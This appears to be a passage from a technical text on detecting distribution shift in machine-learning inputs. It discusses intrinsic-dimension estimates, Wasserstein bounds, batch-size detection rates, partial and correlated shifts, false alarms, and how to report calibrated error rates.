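Network features don't fill a 512-dimensional cube, so their intrinsic dimension s may give a better rate. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density is nearly constant around a point, the ratio μ of the second distance to the first exceeds x with probability x^(−s). TwoNN therefore estimates s as one divided by the average of log μ. A related maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) uses more neighbours.

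*Twins* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies TwoNN to the 768-coordinate features of SigLIP2, an image encoder trained on pictures and text, and to the 128-coordinate codes of the FLUX.2 image autoencoder. *SeeSE3* (2026) reports both estimates for 18 models, at layers chosen for a different purpose. The last column below repeats the audit with the estimated dimension in place of d.

| Features | Estimator | Estimated dimension | n^(−1/s) for n = 50,000 |
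|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, all classes together | TwoNN | 8.5 | 0.28 |
| SigLIP2, one class | TwoNN | 14.7 | 0.48 |
| FLUX.2 autoencoder | TwoNN | about 35 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | TwoNN | 9.6 | 0.32 |
| CLIP | MLE | 7.8 | 0.25 |
| Perception Encoder | TwoNN | 14.9 | 0.48 |
| Perception Encoder | MLE | 6.9 | 0.21 |

These factors are much smaller than 0.98 but still large compared with a shift of 0.05. They also omit the constant. For s = 8.5, Weed and Bach's explicit bound has a constant of about 55, so at 50,000 points the bound is 15 times the diameter. It falls below the diameter at about 6 × 10¹⁴ points.

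The two SigLIP2 estimates of s lead to different plans for collecting data. Halving the factor takes 18 million points if s is 8.5, the pooled estimate, and 1.3 billion if s is 14.7, the estimate within one class. Gong and colleagues attribute the lower pooled estimate to the wide separation between classes. They consider the within-class estimate more faithful for their purpose, generating images of a given class.

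### Why an estimated dimension is not a guarantee

Even the correct dimension would not determine how many balls are needed to cover the data. One three-dimensional surface and 1,000 separate surfaces of the same size both have dimension 3. With 50,000 points on the single surface, the factor is 0.027. If the same points are spread evenly over the 1,000 surfaces, each gets 50 points, and the factor within each is 0.27.

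The dimension estimates may also be wrong. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that TwoNN and MLE underestimate the dimension by more as it grows. They also prove that a Lipschitz layer can't raise the dimension of its input. Yet the estimates for trained networks usually rise through the early layers, so they can't be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

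The location encoder GeoCLIP turns latitude and longitude into a long vector, so by this argument its outputs have dimension at most 2. For locations on land, one estimator in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) estimates their dimension as 25.8 with 5 neighbours and 11.3 with 50. Knowing that the true dimension is 2 would not determine the sample size either, because a tightly folded surface can need as many balls to cover it as a higher-dimensional set does, at every scale that a realistic sample can resolve.

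Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the estimator's calibration and the number of points. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) compare two calibrations of one estimator in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*. On simulated data of dimension 70 whose points vary in overall size, the calibrations give estimates of 22.8 and 66.7. On four pretrained image networks, they differ by 100 to 214 dimensions at the layer with the highest estimate. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) notes that the TwoNN estimate rises with the number of points.

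Linear measures of dimension can be much higher than nonlinear estimates such as TwoNN. *SeeSE3* gives a TwoNN estimate of 9.2 for DINOv2-B, a self-supervised image encoder. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) finds that 610 of the 768 linear components are needed to capture 95% of the variance in DINOv2-B features. The two papers may use different layers, but the numbers need not conflict, because a curved low-dimensional surface can extend in hundreds of directions.

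A user can get a guarantee by counting the occupied cells, as in the earlier bound that needs no dimension. Suppose the features are scaled into the unit cube with limits fixed in advance, and 50,000 feature vectors occupy 500 cells of side 1/2. The reference error is then at most 0.57 with 95% confidence. Bounding the batch error requires a separate count of the cells the batch occupies.

### Batch distances between images

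In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) computed the plug-in W1 between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They solved the linear program with pixel-wise Euclidean distance and got 41.21. If both sets were random draws from the collection, nearly all of that distance is sampling error. They also trained networks as test functions on the same sets for 300,000 updates. After correction for the networks' Lipschitz constants, the resulting estimates were only about a tenth of the linear program's value.

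For a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian, reducing the average distance between two unshifted samples to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points. This estimate extrapolates the trend from pairs of samples with up to 10,000 points each. A typical point is about 4.4 from the centre, so 0.1 is roughly 2% of that distance.

Their experiment with CelebA, a collection of face photographs, reproduces the reversal seen earlier with frozen sensor channels. A batch that repeats the average face was 47.91 from a batch of real faces on average, and a batch of cluster centres was 39.44 away. Another batch of real faces was farther away than either. A detector that raises an alarm only at large distances would therefore miss a camera that always returned the average face.

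Strong entropic regularisation brought the distance between two Gaussian samples of 500 points close to zero. It also shrinks the distance caused by a real shift, though by less. In the limit of strong regularisation, the distance between unshifted samples of this size averages about 0.012. Shifting the mean by 1, which gives a W1 of 1, raises it by about 0.078.

### Detection by batch size

Rabanser and colleagues measured detection directly. They applied ten kinds of simulated shift to MNIST and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotations and missing classes, and used five random splits of the data. At a 5% level, they either computed an MMD or tested each coordinate separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The separate tests used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. The table shows the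 share of shifts detected. (They ran the MMD on at most 1,000 images.)

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Softmax outputs, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell the samples apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

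With 20 images, a detector using softmax outputs caught large shifts 54% of the time. It needed 10,000 images to catch small shifts at the same rate. Yet a W1 bound for raw pixels would be vacuous throughout this range of sample sizes.

Separate tests work with so few images because they don't search over all Lipschitz functions. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 185 points estimate one cumulative distribution function to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Doing this for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image at once takes 518 points. But separate tests miss changes like the parity fault.

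For the missing-class shift, the same inequality gives a rough prediction of the results. Rabanser and colleagues removed 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in one of ten classes. This lowers the class's share by 0.009, 0.047 or 0.1. If the classifier is nearly always right and certain, the softmax output for that class changes its cumulative distribution function by the same amount. With 10,000 reference images and ten tests, a batch of m images detects a difference larger than about

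√(½(1/10,000 + 1/m) · log 400).

| Batch size m | Detectable difference | Predicted detection rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.124 | 0% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.079 | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 33% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 67% | 70% |

The prediction is the number of the three differences that exceed the threshold. Each measured rate comes from about 30 runs, so the close agreement with the prediction is partly luck. Still, a bound matched to a low-dimensional statistic gives the right order of magnitude for the batch size.

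Few studies broadly compare different kinds of method, and Stolte and colleagues knew of none that covered many methods built on different principles. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, a small recent comparison, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested monitoring software on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and ran them on two others. The accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of these. Eight detectors used ResNet-18's features to check batches of 16, 32 and 64 images for shift. Detection generally rose with batch size, but the Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance needed larger batches. Detectors that checked single images had AUROCs of only 71% to 77%.

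Their batch results include only detection rates on shifted batches, and a detector that always raises an alarm would score 100%. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) also measures false alarms at each sample size by drawing both samples from the same distribution.

### When only part of the batch has shifted

Suppose a fraction π of the deployment data comes from a new distribution R and the rest still comes from P. Then Q = (1 − π)P + πR, and for every test function

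E_Q f − E_P f = π(E_R f − E_P f).

Every IPM therefore shrinks by exactly the factor π. If 10% of inputs move by 0.5, W1 is at most 0.05. Reducing the guaranteed error tenfold to match takes about 100 times as many points for one fixed test function, and for the plug-in W1 about 1,000 times as many in three dimensions and 10¹⁰ times as many in ten. If 1% of inputs are affected, W1 can't exceed a hundredth of the diameter, so even the error of 0.072 in the three-dimensional audit is too large.

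In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the detector based on softmax outputs detected 61% of shifts with 50 images when the shift affected the whole batch, 52% when it affected half and 24% when it affected a tenth. With 1,000 images, the rates were 84%, 72% and 54%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection may work better when only a tenth of the batch is affected.

A detector that is mediocre on single inputs can become a good batch test if we count how many inputs it flags. Suppose it flags 5% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs. In an unshifted batch of 500, it flags 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If 10% of the batch is OOD, it flags 47.5 on average, which is more than four standard deviations higher.

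### Dependent data and reused data

Suppose a test function's values on successive video frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation decays geometrically as the gap between frames grows. The variance of the average is then about 19 times what it would be for independent frames, so 500 frames estimate the average about as well as 26 independent ones. A bound computed with m = 500 would be wrong, however small it was. Rabanser and colleagues leave correlated data streams as an open problem.

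Dependence can also distort the estimated dimension. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IdEst*, place up to 200 evenly spaced points on a helix, which has dimension 1. Most points are therefore equally far from their two nearest neighbours, so log μ is near zero and the TwoNN estimate grows without limit. An estimator based on the shortest tree that links all the points recovers the correct value.

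Features trained on the reference sample cause a different error. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) points out that classifiers often pull the features of each class into a tight cluster on the training images but not on the test images. A new ID batch then looks shifted. In the audit, someone who trained a classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images should use the 10,000 test images as the reference sample. For s = 8.5, this raises the factor n^(−1/s) only from 0.28 to 0.34.

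False alarms accumulate over repeated tests. With 100 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. Limiting that probability to 5% with a Bonferroni correction requires testing each batch at the 0.0005 level. A permutation test then needs at least 1,999 relabellings, and calibration on held-out batches of 500 points needs about a million points, 20 times the reference data in the audit.

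Repeated testing weakens the theoretical bounds much less. In the three-dimensional audit, covering 100 batches raises η from 0.39 to 0.42. For monitoring with no planned end, we can allow batch t a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)), since these probabilities sum to δ over all batches. The bound for the hundredth batch is then 0.44.

### Shifts that do no harm

A detector may correctly report a shift that is unimportant. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, so that the reference images and the batch showed different angles. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the handwritten sixes lean differently.

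Pixel distances make this problem worse. Stanczuk and colleagues show that slightly altering a photograph can move it farther in pixel distance than replacing it with a picture of something else. Distances between learned representations can follow accuracy more closely. In *TabMF* (2026), the distance between the embeddings of an ID and an OOD dataset had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published drop in accuracy, though across only nine tasks.

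A user needs some labels to find out whether a particular shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to separate the reference data from the batch, then label the batch images it considers most different. The deployed model's accuracy on these images indicates whether the shift is harmful, though it can overstate the damage to the whole batch. Labelling 185 random deployment inputs instead gives the model's accuracy to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the input dimension.

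### What to do with a vacuous bound

A vacuous bound can still show where more effort would be wasted. In the ten-dimensional audit with a batch of 500, the reference sample contributes 0.54 to η and the batch 0.86. Unlimited reference data would still leave a bound of 0.91, and increasing the batch to 50,000 would leave it above 1. Projecting the data onto three fixed coordinates reduces the bound to 0.39 without new data, but this is useful only if the shift is visible in those coordinates.

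Before acting on a large term in a bound, the user should check whether it comes from the problem itself or only from the proof. The nearest-point lower bound shows that dimension is a real obstacle for W1. The factor 1/p_min in the WOOD bound comes from the proof, so training a classifier to avoid small probabilities would improve the published bound without necessarily improving detection.

When the bound on W1 is vacuous, the user can report calibrated error rates instead. The user can split the 50,000 points into 59 held-out batches of 500 and a reference sample of 20,500. If the detector raises an alarm when a new batch's distance from the reference sample is among the three largest of the 60 distances, the average false-alarm probability is at most 5%. In ten dimensions, the smaller reference sample raises n^(−1/d) only from 0.34 to 0.37.

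The detection rate has to be stated for a particular shift, affected fraction and batch size. Testing 185 independent shifted batches estimates it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The report should give the average distance between unshifted batches, so that readers don't mistake an estimated distance of 0.3 for a shift of 0.3. It should also state how many batches the detector will check and how far apart in time the points in them were collected.
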